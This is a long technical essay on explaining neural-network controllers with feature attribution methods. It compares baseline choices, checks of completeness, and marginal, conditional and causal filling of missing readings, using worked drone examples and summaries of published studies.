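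Some machines have no equilibrium that is useful to compare against. A racing drone is never meant to hover, and a car on a motorway has many ordinary speeds. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) calls the "null" state of a dynamical system ambiguous. In weather prediction, it could be the seasonal average, a reference forecast or another simulation run, depending on what the explanation is for. The average state is a risky default, because a system with many variables may never be in it, and a network's output there may mean little. Zero can be a worse default. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) notes that zero is harmless in a heat equation, where it means no heat, but that in a model of flow through porous material, zero permeability blocks the flow altogether.

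Another option is to use the controller's average action as the baseline instead of choosing a baseline state. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the average output as more intuitive than a chosen input, which can be arbitrary. But the average depends on the recorded data, so a record of emergency landings gives a different average from a record of calm hovering. The average may also be an action that the controller never takes. For example, if a car passes obstacles on the left half the time and on the right half the time, its average action is to steer straight ahead, which would hit the obstacle.

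The average action can also differ from the action at the average reading. Suppose controller C's record has two states, one a metre below target and one a metre above, both with zero climb rate. The controller outputs 0 at the average reading, (0, 0), but its average action is 3. Attributions that sum to zero relative to one of these baselines therefore sum to 3 or −3 relative to the other.

Hentschel argues that people should choose a baseline by starting with the question they want to answer, instead of justifying it by properties of the input, such as being black or average. The standard question, on this view, is why the model outputs this value rather than a neutral one, meaning the best constant prediction for someone who knows nothing about the case. For regression, that is the average outcome. Any baseline should therefore produce the neutral output, and other baselines bring in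 extra information. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) had already proposed choosing baselines for neutrality, because all-zero and average inputs do not let the user set the reference output. *FRInGe* (2026) also defines its reference point by the model's predictions rather than its inputs.

Choosing a neutral baseline fixes the sum of the attributions but not the individual attributions. If hovering is the neutral action for controller A, every baseline in the table above with a baseline action of 0 is neutral, yet these baselines give the height error attributions of +2, −2 and 0. Hentschel acknowledges that neutral inputs usually form a curve or surface, and prefers to average over the recorded states near it. If an audit requires a single baseline, Hentschel suggests the neutral point closest to the average input.

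For controller A with readings that average zero, the neutral point closest to the average reading is (0, 0), which is also the equilibrium. For controller C with an average action of 3, the equilibrium is not a neutral point. The neutral points lie on two parallel lines, and the closest points on them, (0.8, −0.4) and (−0.8, 0.4), are equally far from the average reading, so both satisfy the rule for choosing a baseline. With the first as the baseline, Integrated Gradients attributes +0.6 to the height error and −3.6 to the climb rate. With the second, it attributes −5.4 and +2.4. Both pairs sum to −3, but the attributions for each reading have opposite signs.

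Hentschel's definition of neutral also applies imperfectly to controllers. A regression model learns from known outcomes, and their average is the obvious uninformed guess. A controller trained by reward has no such list of correct actions. Its uninformed action could be its average action or the best constant action. For a drone, the best constant action would presumably be hover thrust, which again suggests the equilibrium as the baseline. Hentschel also allows for other questions. To explain why a bank rejected a loan application, the natural comparison is with accepted applications. Similarly, an engineer who wants to know why a drone slowed its climb could reasonably use the state a second earlier as the baseline.

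For a controller that holds a set point, the equilibrium seems the best default baseline, because the meaning of the controller's action there does not depend on which flights were recorded. *OperatorSHAP* recommends reporting whichever baseline is used together with the attributions. In its tests, switching between a zero baseline and an average one did not meaningfully change the faithfulness scores, so such scores may give an engineer little help in choosing a baseline.

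## Does a correct sum show that the attributions are right?

A correct sum is weak evidence that the attributions are right, because it is a single equation in $n$ numbers and leaves $n - 1$ of them free. For the drone under controller A, (+2, −2) sums to zero, but so do (+4, −4), (−2, +2) and (+200, −200). The robot arm has eight readings, so someone could make up seven attributions for one of its outputs and choose the eighth to make the sum correct.

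Checking the sum detects only the total error across the attributions, so errors that cancel go undetected. A wrong sum is more informative. If the attributions from Integrated Gradients add up to something far from the difference in output, the software probably used too few points along the line or contains a mistake.

Attributions that have the correct sum can still be wrong in two ways. An approximate calculation may produce values that differ from those the method defines, such as the exact Shapley values. The exact values may also misrepresent how the controller chooses its actions.

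### Estimators that impose the sum

Some estimators produce the correct sum by construction, so a correct sum is not evidence that their attributions are accurate. Kernel SHAP's weighted regression, for example, forces the right total even if it has sampled far too few subsets to estimate the individual attributions well.

In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) train a second neural network, the explainer, to output all the attributions for an input in one step. On three datasets, Kernel SHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations to match the explainer's accuracy. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) adapt the idea to trained policies and call the result FastSVERL.

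Nothing in the explainer forces its outputs to add up, so both methods apply a correction. If $\hat\phi_i$ is the raw estimate for feature $i$, the corrected one is

$$\hat\phi_i + \frac{1}{n}\Bigl(v(N) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_j \hat\phi_j\Bigr).$$

The bracket is the leftover, the amount by which the raw estimates miss the required total. Each feature receives an equal share of it.

Suppose an explainer gives attributions of (+5, −3) for controller A. The total should be 0 but is 2, so the correction subtracts 1 from each attribution, giving (+4, −4). These sum to zero, but both are twice as large as they should be. An engineer who checked the total would notice the error in the raw attributions but not in the corrected ones.

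The correction still reduces the sum of the squared errors from 10 to 8, because it changes the errors from +3 and −1 to +2 and −2. Jethani and colleagues prove that the correction always brings the estimates closer to the true Shapley values by this measure. Any set of errors consists of an average error, which all features share, and a remainder that sums to zero, and the correction removes only the average.

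However, the correction can make a single attribution worse. Suppose controller A also received the battery temperature and ignored it, and the explainer correctly gave that reading zero. The correction would turn (+5, −3, 0) into about (+4.33, −3.67, −0.67), and the temperature would appear to reduce thrust.

Sharing the leftover equally follows from how the explainer is trained. Training samples sets of features and penalises the explainer when the attributions of a set $S$ do not add up to $v(S) - v(\varnothing)$, but it never samples the full set. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) calls the training objective biased and the correction necessary for that reason or a closely related one. Without the constraint on the total, even a perfect explainer misses the Shapley values, but by the same amount for every feature, because the objective treats all features alike.

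Controller D shows this in numbers. It computes

$$u = e\,w^2 - 2w,$$

which is not a sensible way to fly a drone but is a simple case of two readings that interact. At $e = 1$, $w = 2$ it outputs $4 - 4 = 0$, and it also outputs 0 at the baseline (0, 0). With only the height error known it outputs 0, and with only the climb rate known it outputs −4. The only sets that training samples here are the two single readings, so a perfect explainer would learn (0, −4). The leftover is +4, each reading receives +2, and the result is (+2, −2), which is exactly the Shapley value of each reading.

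Beechey and Şimşek prove more generally that the corrected attributions are exact if the explainer is flexible enough and training finds the best possible solution. The correction is therefore a legitimate last step of the calculation, but it cannot show whether the training went well.

To test whether the attributions were right, Beechey and Şimşek compared FastSVERL's output with exact values in small problems, including a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states. When they explained the agent's expected reward in that game, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. A typical error was therefore less than 0.1, in a game whose total reward lies between −2 and +1. Errors were also low in a version with 15 features and more than 100,000 states, about the largest for which they could compute exact values.

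FastSVERL usually learns the characteristic function first and then trains the explainer on that approximation. Beechey and Şimşek found that errors in the first step made the final attributions less accurate. Training the explainer on single sampled states instead avoided this problem and halved the training time.

Their largest games have 24 to 36 features and up to at least 280 billion states. Computing exact values is infeasible at that size, so they report only that training converged reliably to a low loss. They warn that this loss does not measure accuracy, because an explainer can fit an approximate characteristic function well and still be wrong about the true one. Yet the attributions in these games sum as correctly as those in the small ones. A better sign of accuracy is that, in one example from the largest game, the explainer gave roughly zero to the slots for guesses the agent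 had not yet made. The correction that fixes the sum does not produce such zeros and could only have moved them away from zero.

### Complete methods that disagree

Exact calculation does not settle the matter, because exact Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can still differ, as they did for the smaller of two numbers. For controller D, the Shapley values are (+2, −2). Integrated Gradients follows the line from (0, 0) to (1, 2), on which $e = t$ and $w = 2t$:

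$$\mathrm{IG}_e = 1 \times \int_0^1 w^2\,dt = \int_0^1 4t^2\,dt = \tfrac{4}{3},$$

$$\mathrm{IG}_w = 2 \times \int_0^1 (2ew - 2)\,dt = 2\int_0^1 (4t^2 - 2)\,dt = -\tfrac{4}{3}.$$

Both pairs of attributions sum to zero, so the sum gives no reason to prefer either. They also use the same baseline, and differ only in how they divide the joint term $e\,w^2$, which is worth 4. Shapley values split it equally. Integrated Gradients gives two thirds of it to the climb rate, because $w$ is squared and so contributes twice as much as $e$ to the term's growth along the line.

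Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often such conflicts arise in practice. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal where one explanation counted a past bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it against the refusal. Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement. They also showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would trust. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

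The interviewees judged disagreement by which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. All but one thought the numbers were not comparable between methods. By these criteria, the two explanations of controller D agree perfectly. The criteria are too lenient for a controller, because both methods' attributions are in units of thrust, so they can be compared, and 2 is 50% larger than 4/3.

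Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, are less pessimistic. They generated data from formulas in which each variable has a separate effect, trained networks on it, and checked whether the attributions rose and fell with the known effects. Methods based on Shapley values tracked the effects closely, as did Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT when the baseline was the average input, but plain slopes did not.

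Koenen and Wright conclude that disagreement comes mainly from different baselines. In such data, changing the baseline shifts all of a feature's attributions by the same amount. This can change which feature ranks highest in a given case, but not how well the attributions track the true effects across cases.

However, Koenen and Wright's data contained no interactions, and the conflict over controller D comes entirely from interaction. When every feature acts separately, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients give identical attributions from the same baseline. Their result is therefore reassuring for controllers whose readings act nearly independently, but it does not extend to a controller that reacts differently to height error depending on the climb rate.

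### Testing every subset

Completeness compares the attributions with what happens when all the readings return to baseline. A natural extension is to make the same comparison for some of the readings. Write $x_{\setminus S}$ for the input with the readings in $S$ reset to their baseline values. The test is whether

$$\sum_{i \in S} a_i = F(x) - F(x_{\setminus S}).$$

Ancona and colleagues call this property Sensitivity-n, where n is the number of readings in the removed subset. A method has Sensitivity-1 if it passes for every single reading, Sensitivity-2 if it passes for every pair, and so on. Completeness is the case in which the subset contains all the readings. It is thus one test out of $2^n$, with $n$ now the total number of readings. (The empty subset passes automatically.)

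For the drone there are only three subsets to try:

| Readings reset | Controller A: change in action | Controller A: attributions | Controller D: change in action | Controller D: Shapley values | Controller D: Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $e$ | +2 | +2 | +4 | +2 | +4/3 |
| $w$ | −2 | −2 | 0 | −2 | −4/3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here the change is the actual action minus the action after the reset. Controller A passes the test in every row, while controller D passes only the last, which is completeness. Controller D has the same Shapley values as controller A, but resetting the height error changes its action by 4 instead of 2, and resetting the climb rate does not change it.

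No attribution method could satisfy all the rows for controller D, because the first two require attributions of +4 and 0, while the last requires the attributions to sum to zero.

The same reasoning shows exactly which functions can pass. Suppose some set of attributions passes for every subset. Rearranging the test gives

$$F(x_{\setminus S}) = F(x) - \sum_{i \in S} a_i \quad \text{for every } S.$$

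The output at each tested point is then the original output minus a fixed amount for each reading that was reset, regardless of which other readings were reset. This means the function is additive on the tested points, so the readings do not interact there. Conversely, if the function is additive on those points, attributions equal to the effect of resetting each reading alone pass every test.

Ancona and colleagues state the condition as linearity, which is stricter than necessary for Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. Their proof assumes that a nonlinear model must contain two features that interact, but $u = 2e^3 - w$ is nonlinear and has no interaction. Both methods give it (+2, −2) at $e = 1$, $w = 2$, and it passes all three tests. Their intuition that one number per feature is too few to describe interactions is still sound.

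Since real networks will not pass exactly, Ancona and colleagues measured how close they come. For each input and subset size, they drew 100 random subsets and calculated the correlation between the summed attributions and the change in output. Removing one feature at a time gave the highest correlations for small subsets, as expected, because it passes Sensitivity-1 by definition. Its correlation fell steadily as the subsets grew, and Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT did better on large ones. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods scored close to 1 because the network was nearly linear. However, correlation is unaffected by scale, so attributions that are all twice too large score as well as correct ones.

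A small controller can be tested on every subset instead of a sample. With a single baseline, the 131,072 subsets of a 17-number drone state take about one second for a network that computes a command in 7 microseconds. An engineer would learn far more from the largest mismatch over all subsets than from the sum, and would also detect the problem with controller C, whose zero attributions fail the test on every subset containing a single reading.

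### Completeness against local consistency

A saliency map is an explanation that gives each input one importance score. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) prove in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that completeness conflicts with another property people might want from such a map.

Networks built from ReLUs are piecewise linear, meaning that their input space divides into regions and the network follows one linear formula within each. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that an explanation should depend only on that formula, and so stay the same throughout a region. They call this property weak dependence on the input, and the slopes of the output have it.

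If completeness means that the attributions add up to the change in output, it conflicts with the requirement that they stay fixed throughout a region, because their sum is then fixed too, while the output usually varies. Even controller A cannot satisfy both requirements. Srinivas and Fleuret use a much looser definition of completeness, which lets the reader combine the attributions with the input in any way that recovers the output. Under this definition, the slopes 2 and −1 are a complete explanation of controller A, because multiplying them by the readings gives the action.

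The same conflict arises for piecewise-linear networks in general. A linear formula in $D$ inputs has $D$ weights and a constant, or bias, for a total of $D + 1$ numbers, but a saliency map has only $D$. Two different formulas must therefore share the same map, and a reader could not recover both outputs from it. This assumes that the map varies continuously with the weights, since otherwise one number could encode two. A baseline does not help in general, because the constants in the baseline's region and the input's region can vary independently. The exceptions are networks with no biases, linear models, and cases where the baseline and the input lie in the same region.

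The example uses Integrated Gradients with baseline (0, 0). The function is $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise.

| Input | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

At all three inputs the formula is $3x_1 + x_2$, so the output is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$. Yet $x_2$ appears more important at the first input, equally important at the second and less important at the third. The ranking changes because Integrated Gradients also counts the part of the line near the baseline, where $x_2$ matters more, and that part is a larger share of a short line than of a long one.

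Srinivas and Fleuret call these attributions counter-intuitive, but they are correct as shares of the total change since the baseline and mislead only if someone reads them as sensitivities. The theorem rules out a single set of input scores that can be read both ways. Srinivas and Fleuret's solution is to score the network's biases as well as its inputs, which satisfies both properties. But this gives part of the credit to internal constants, which mean little to someone who wants to know how a drone uses its sensors.

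### Deletion and insertion scores

Researchers often compare attribution methods using deletion scores. They replace the features with a baseline value one at a time, in order from largest attribution to smallest, and plot the output. If the explanation is faithful, the output should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve counts as good. For insertion scores, they start from a baseline input and add the features in the same order, and a quick rise counts as good. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that these scores are appealing because neither needs a known correct answer. However, both need a replacement value.

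Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 methods on an image classifier and found that the deletion ranking changed considerably with the replacement value. They also proved that the best method for a linear model depends on how deletion changes a feature. Integrated Gradients is among the best possible methods if deletion sets the feature to zero, but methods based on plain slopes are best if deletion adds random noise.

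Controller A shows why. Setting either reading to zero changes the action by 2 units of thrust. But if we add the same amount of noise to each reading, the change in the action depends only on the slopes, so the height error has the larger effect.

Insertion rankings were more stable, but Picard and colleagues do not find this reassuring. About 80% of the insertion score came from heavily altered images, unlike those the network was trained on, so a method could score well just by quickly restoring a normal-looking image. None of the existing replacement values they tried removed information without also producing unnatural images.

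The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that four common faithfulness scores, including deletion and insertion, rank methods differently. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately incorrect attribution that can outscore leading methods. Researchers still rely on these scores. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), for example, optimises attributions for the areas under the insertion and deletion curves, though it acknowledges that such scores can be sensitive to their settings. A high score is not independent evidence of faithfulness when the method directly optimises that score. As a separate check, the paper compares the attributions for the trained network with those for a network with random weights.

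Deletion scores work even less well for controllers than for image classifiers. When the attributions sum to zero, the curve starts and ends at the same action. For controller A, deleting the height error and then the climb rate takes the thrust from 0 to −2 and back to 0, so it is unclear what a quick fall in the curve would mean. The scores also depend only on the order of the attributions, so the faulty (+4, −4) from the corrected explainer scores as well as the true (+2, −2). Resetting the height error alone reveals the mistake, because the action changes by 2, not 4.

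## How much depends on the way missing readings are filled in?

Computing Shapley values requires finding the action a controller would take given only some of its readings, but its network cannot run unless every input has a value. The analyst must therefore substitute values for the missing readings.

Beechey and colleagues consider two ways around this and reject both. Training a new controller for each subset of readings solves a different learning problem, and the new controller may act nothing like the original. Feeding the network a special value that stands for "missing" also fails, because a network that was never trained on that value won't necessarily treat it as missing information. The remaining option is to fill the gaps with ordinary values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes how to fill them as often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution.

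### Marginal and conditional filling

A single baseline, such as a drone at rest on target, fills every gap with a fixed value. SHAP instead draws on a record of states, usually ones the controller has visited. Let $X$ be a state drawn at random from this record, $x_S$ the known readings of the state we want to explain, and $X_{\bar S}$ the values that $X$ has for the unknown readings. Marginal filling splices the two together and averages the output:

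$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[F(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

It takes no account of whether the drawn values fit the known ones. Conditional filling averages the output only over recorded states that agree with the known readings:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[F(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

Suppose controller A, $u = 2e - w$, has visited only (0, 0) and (1, 2), equally often, and we want to explain its action at (1, 2).

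| | Single baseline (0, 0) | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with nothing known | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output with only $e = 1$ known | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Output with only $w = 2$ known | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Output with both known | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution of $e$ | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| Attribution of $w$ | −2 | −1 | 0 |

When only the height error is known, marginal filling sets the climb rate to 0 half the time and to 2 the other half. The controller outputs 2 at (1, 0) and 0 at (1, 2), so the average is 1. Conditional filling uses only recorded states in which the drone is 1 metre low. The only such state is (1, 2) itself, where the output is 0.

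All three pairs of attributions are for the same controller and sum to zero. But marginal filling also evaluates the controller at (1, 0) and (0, 2), which the drone never visited.

In most flight records, the readings are correlated less perfectly than this. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, works out the conditional attributions for a linear model with two correlated inputs. Suppose that height error and climb rate both average zero, have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$, and that the expected value of each is proportional to the other. At (1, 2), the formula for controller A then becomes

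$$\phi_e = 2 - 2.5\rho, \qquad \phi_w = -2 + 2.5\rho.$$

Without correlation, the attributions to height error and climb rate are +2 and −2. At $\rho = 0.8$ both are zero, and at $\rho = 0.9$ their signs reverse, giving −0.25 and +0.25. The reversal happens because, at $\rho = 0.9$, a drone with a climb rate of 2 is expected to be about 1.8 metres low, where controller A would output $2 \times 1.8 - 2 = 1.6$. Learning that the drone is only 1 metre low then lowers the expected output by 1.6, to 0. If the height error is learned before the climb rate, it raises the expected output by 1.1. The attribution to height error is the average of −1.6 and +1.1, which is −0.25. Anyone who mistook these signs for the control law would think that controller A pushes the drone down when it is too low.

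### The case for marginal filling

Conditional filling can give credit to a reading that the network does not use. For example, the controller $u = 2e$ ignores the climb rate. With the same two recorded states, it outputs 2 at (1, 2) and its average output is 1, so the attributions at (1, 2) must sum to 1. Marginal filling gives +1 to the height error and 0 to the climb rate. Conditional filling gives 1/2 to each, because either reading alone identifies the state in this record.

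In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use an example of this kind to argue that conditional filling is the wrong way to drop a feature. The example does not contradict the nullity axiom, because the axiom applies to the characteristic function $v$ and not to the network's output $F$, which is the function the engineer cares about. Revealing the climb rate changes $v$ here, even though it never changes $F$.

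Their main argument is causal. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the real quantities, such as a drone's height, from the numbers that arrive at the network's inputs. The real quantities may influence one another in complicated ways, but anyone with access to the software could type a 1 into the height input and leave the others alone. To measure the effect of an input, we should therefore set it and let the remaining inputs vary as they normally do, which is exactly marginal filling. In the notation of causal inference,

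$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[F(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

where $Y$ is the network's output and $do$ marks a value that someone sets instead of merely observing. The only causal knowledge this requires is that the inputs cause the output.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations but approximated them with marginal ones, which are easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal expectations are the correct choice, and that researchers who tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional ones more accurately made it worse.

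Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same problem in a real model. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients with ten features each. The trained model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement, but conditional filling also gave nonzero attributions to the other seven features.

They also point out a problem with sparse data. If none of the readings in a state occurs anywhere else in the record, any one of them identifies the state. The first reading in each order then gets all the credit, so averaging over orders gives every reading an equal share. This would be the normal case for controllers, because sensor readings with several decimal places rarely repeat exactly. If the action also equals the average action, every attribution is zero, whatever the controller computes.

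One remedy is to accept near matches. Sundararajan and Najmi tried counting values as equal if they were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations, but the two settings gave different attributions, and they saw no clear way to choose between them. Another option is to train a second model to estimate which values go together. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the conditional distribution is typically unknown, and uses large pretrained models for tabular data to estimate it. The explanation of a controller then depends partly on how good the second model is.

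Rozenfeld's objection is more fundamental. With two features, conditional attributions are the average of the attributions under two assumptions, that the first feature causes the second and that the second causes the first. On this view, conditional filling treats correlation as causation in both directions at once, whereas marginal filling has the practical problems of thin data and poor extrapolation. The objection has less force for a drone than for most models, because height error does affect climb rate through the controller, and climb rate affects height error through the drone's motion, although both effects take time.

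### The case for conditional filling

Marginal filling can create inputs that make no sense. Rozenfeld, who still prefers this method, gives the example of a person under 16 with a driving licence. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, consider such inputs the clearest reason to avoid it. Neural networks can produce erratic outputs on inputs unlike their training data, and an explanation that averages over those outputs is unreliable.

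Frye and colleagues tested this on artificial data for which they knew the right explanation. Each data point had 20 features. In ordinary points, all 20 were close to 0 or all were close to 1, while in outliers the first five were close to one of these values and the rest were close to the other. The researchers trained an outlier detector that made no mistakes, then tested whether the first five features of each outlier received the five largest attributions. With marginal filling, this test failed for a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional filling failed far less often. Marginal filling did worse because it splices points near 0 with points near 1, which creates new outliers.

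A drone could have the same problem. Suppose it carries two altimeters and its controller cuts the thrust if they disagree. Marginal filling would pair one altimeter's current reading with the other's reading from a random moment, and the two would nearly always disagree. The explanation of a routine action would then mostly reflect the controller's emergency behaviour.

Frye and colleagues also argue that two models that behave identically on real data should get the same explanation. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, then adjusted it to suppress its dependence on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data, presumably by relying on features correlated with sex. Its marginal attribution for sex fell to zero, while the conditional attributions stayed similar. The marginal result is correct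 for an engineer who wants to know which inputs the new network uses, but falsely reassuring for an auditor looking for discrimination.

Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional filling for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. They argue that, among all policies that see only the readings in $S$, the conditional average stays closest to the original policy's actions, measured by mean squared error over the states the controller visits. That makes it a natural estimate of how the controller would act with less information. They also argue that if marginal filling runs a policy in a state that does not exist, nobody can interpret the resulting change in action.

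Beechey and colleagues are less convincing on unused readings. They say that giving zero credit to a reading the policy ignores matters little because neural networks tend to use every input at least slightly. But the same problem arises when a network barely uses a reading such as the climb rate, which would get a tiny attribution under marginal filling and could get close to half the total under conditional filling. Beechey and colleagues also give no worked example with continuous actions, since it would require estimating how often the controller visits each part of a continuous range of states.

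### Which question is the engineer asking?

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right method depends on the goal. Marginal filling suits people who want to understand a particular model, and conditional filling suits people who want to learn about the world the data came from.

They support this with two experiments. In the first, they explained a model that predicts whether borrowers will default, then reset each applicant's features to their averages, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster with marginal rankings than with conditional ones. In the second, they took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and trained a sparse linear model to predict it. Here the conditional rankings recovered more of the 40 genes, because the model often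 used only one gene from a correlated group.

The loan result was to be expected, because in a linear model, resetting a feature to its average changes the output by exactly its marginal attribution. Janzing and colleagues' numerical tests have the same weakness, since they compare both methods with a "true" attribution for linear models that is marginal by definition. Such experiments confirm that each method computes what it is defined to compute, but they cannot show which definition an engineer should choose.

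For the drone, the definitions correspond to these questions:

| Filling | Question |
|---|---|
| Single baseline | How does this action differ from the action in one chosen state? |
| Marginal | What would the network output if we set these inputs and took the others from ordinary flights? |
| Conditional | What action would we expect if we knew only these readings? |

The zeros in the conditional column of the first table are a correct answer to the last of these questions, but they don't show how the controller uses its readings. The controller's action is 0 in both recorded states, so an observer learns nothing new about the action from a reading.

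A second controller that computes $u = 100\,(2e - w)$ outputs 0 in the two recorded states, as controller A does, so conditional filling gives both controllers attributions of (0, 0). Marginal filling gives (+1, −1) for controller A and (+100, −100) for the second. If a gust stops the climb and puts the drone at (1, 0), controller A adds 2 units of thrust and the second adds 200. The drone had never been in that state before, but it can get there, and the motors would then receive the output that Frye and colleagues would call garbage.

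For a controller, it matters whether the spliced states can occur. It is reasonable to run the network on a state that is merely missing from the record, like (1, 0). Running it on a physically impossible state makes sense only if the engineer is worried about a broken sensor, which could produce such a combination. Marginal filling therefore seems the better default for finding out how a controller responds to its inputs, provided someone checks the spliced states. In a small system, an engineer can compute both versions and, if they differ, find which spliced states cause the difference.

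### Causal filling and the robot lever

Both methods ignore which quantities drive which in the real world. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, propose a method that takes this into account. It defines

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[F(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr],$$

which looks like the expression in Janzing and colleagues' argument but means something different. Here $do$ sets the real quantity, such as the drone's height, and the other quantities respond to the change. A feature can therefore earn credit for a direct effect on the output and for an indirect effect through other features. Marginal filling counts only direct effects.

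One of their examples is a model that takes season and temperature as inputs but uses only temperature to predict bicycle rentals. Suppose each degree adds one rental and the temperature averages 10 degrees over the year, 5 in winter and 15 in autumn. On a 13-degree day, the prediction is 3 rentals above average. Marginal filling attributes all 3 to temperature in either season. Causal filling attributes −2.5 to season and +5.5 to temperature in winter, when 13 degrees is unusually warm. In autumn, when 13 degrees is rather cool, it attributes +2.5 to season and +0.5 to temperature.

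Conditional filling gives the same numbers in this example, but it does not distinguish cause from effect. If a model of hotel bookings used only the season, conditional filling would still attribute part of the prediction to the temperature, although warming the air would not change the season. Causal filling would give the temperature an attribution of zero, but it requires somebody to supply the causal structure.

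Remman and colleagues trained the network for their robot arm in two simulators, one fast and one more realistic, and then ran it on the real arm for 15 episodes. They chose three moments from these episodes to explain, when the arm was pushing, grasping and pulling the lever. They used the episodes without these moments as the background record. They computed each explanation with Kernel SHAP, which fills in missing readings marginally, and with causal SHAP, their version of Heskes and colleagues' method.

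The causal structure took the form of an ordering, in which earlier readings may affect later ones:

1. the lever's target angle
2. the three joint angles
3. the gripper opening and the two distances from the gripper to the lever
4. the lever's current angle

Remman and colleagues admit that this is partly wrong. The target angle affects none of the other readings but had to be placed somewhere, and the joint angles do not necessarily affect the gripper opening. The software could not represent either fact. The first error seems to have had little effect, since both methods gave the target angle about the same attributions.

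Causal SHAP generally gave more credit than Kernel SHAP to the joint angles and less to the distances. The difference was clearest while the arm was pulling, when the two distances made up over half of the total size of the Kernel SHAP values for three of the four outputs. The lever's current angle, which was last in the ordering, lost credit under causal SHAP. It had the lowest attributions of all at the moment of grasping, which Remman and colleagues found curious because grasping the lever requires information about where it is. They suspect that causal SHAP passed some of the lever angle's credit to readings earlier in the ordering.

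They conclude that causal knowledge can bring explanations closer to human intuition, since people expect a controller that moves joints to depend on joint angles. But intuition was the only standard they used, so the study is evidence that the explanations are more plausible, not that they are more faithful. The ordering pushed credit towards the joints. Bending a joint changes the gripper's distance from the lever, and causal SHAP credits the joint angle for this even if the network uses only the distance. This is useful for understanding the arm as a physical system, but it would mislead an engineer who wanted to know what happens if a joint sensor fails while the distance readings stay correct.

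### How many recorded states are enough?

Marginal filling also requires choosing how many recorded states to average over. Drawing one state from controller A's two-state record gives attributions of either (+2, −2) or (0, 0), depending on the state. The average over many draws approaches (+1, −1), and the typical error in each attribution is $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ draws, or 0.1 for a hundred.

In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues measured this error for trained controllers in six simulated tasks, one landing a spacecraft and the others moving five kinds of jointed robot. The controllers had between 8 and 27 readings and between 2 and 8 outputs. For each task, they recorded ten episodes, which gave about 1,700 states for the spacecraft and 10,000 for each robot. They reduced these to background sets of 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100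 or 1,000 states, either by random sampling or by grouping similar states and keeping the centre of each group. They used Kernel SHAP to explain 1,000 other states with each set, repeated everything five times, and treated the values from the largest sets as the reference.

With random sampling, the error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$ in all six tasks, as it does for any average of independent draws. Clustering gave smaller errors. For the spacecraft with 100 background states, the fitted curves give an error of about 0.05 standard deviations of the action for sampling and 0.01 for clustering. Engelhardt and colleagues judged even five states to be enough, because the error was already well below the normal variation in the SHAP values. They recommend clustering because it took at most a few minutes, while computing the SHAP values could take hours. However, the centre of a group is an average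 of several states, so the controller may never have visited it.

These results show that the estimates are stable, so using a smaller background set can save computation. They do not show that the estimates are faithful, because the reference values came from the same method with a larger background set. Kernel SHAP would converge just as smoothly even if most of the spliced states were impossible. A larger sample also cannot make up for an unsuitable record, such as one that contains only flights in calm air.

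## Can the attributions predict how the action would change?

When a drone under controller A, $u = 2e - w$, is a metre too low and climbing at 2 metres per second, its height error gets an attribution of +2. Most people would take this to mean that the drone would get more thrust if it were lower. That is correct for controller A, where another 10 centimetres of height error adds 0.2 to the thrust.

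Controller B computes

$$u = 7e - 5e^2 - w.$$

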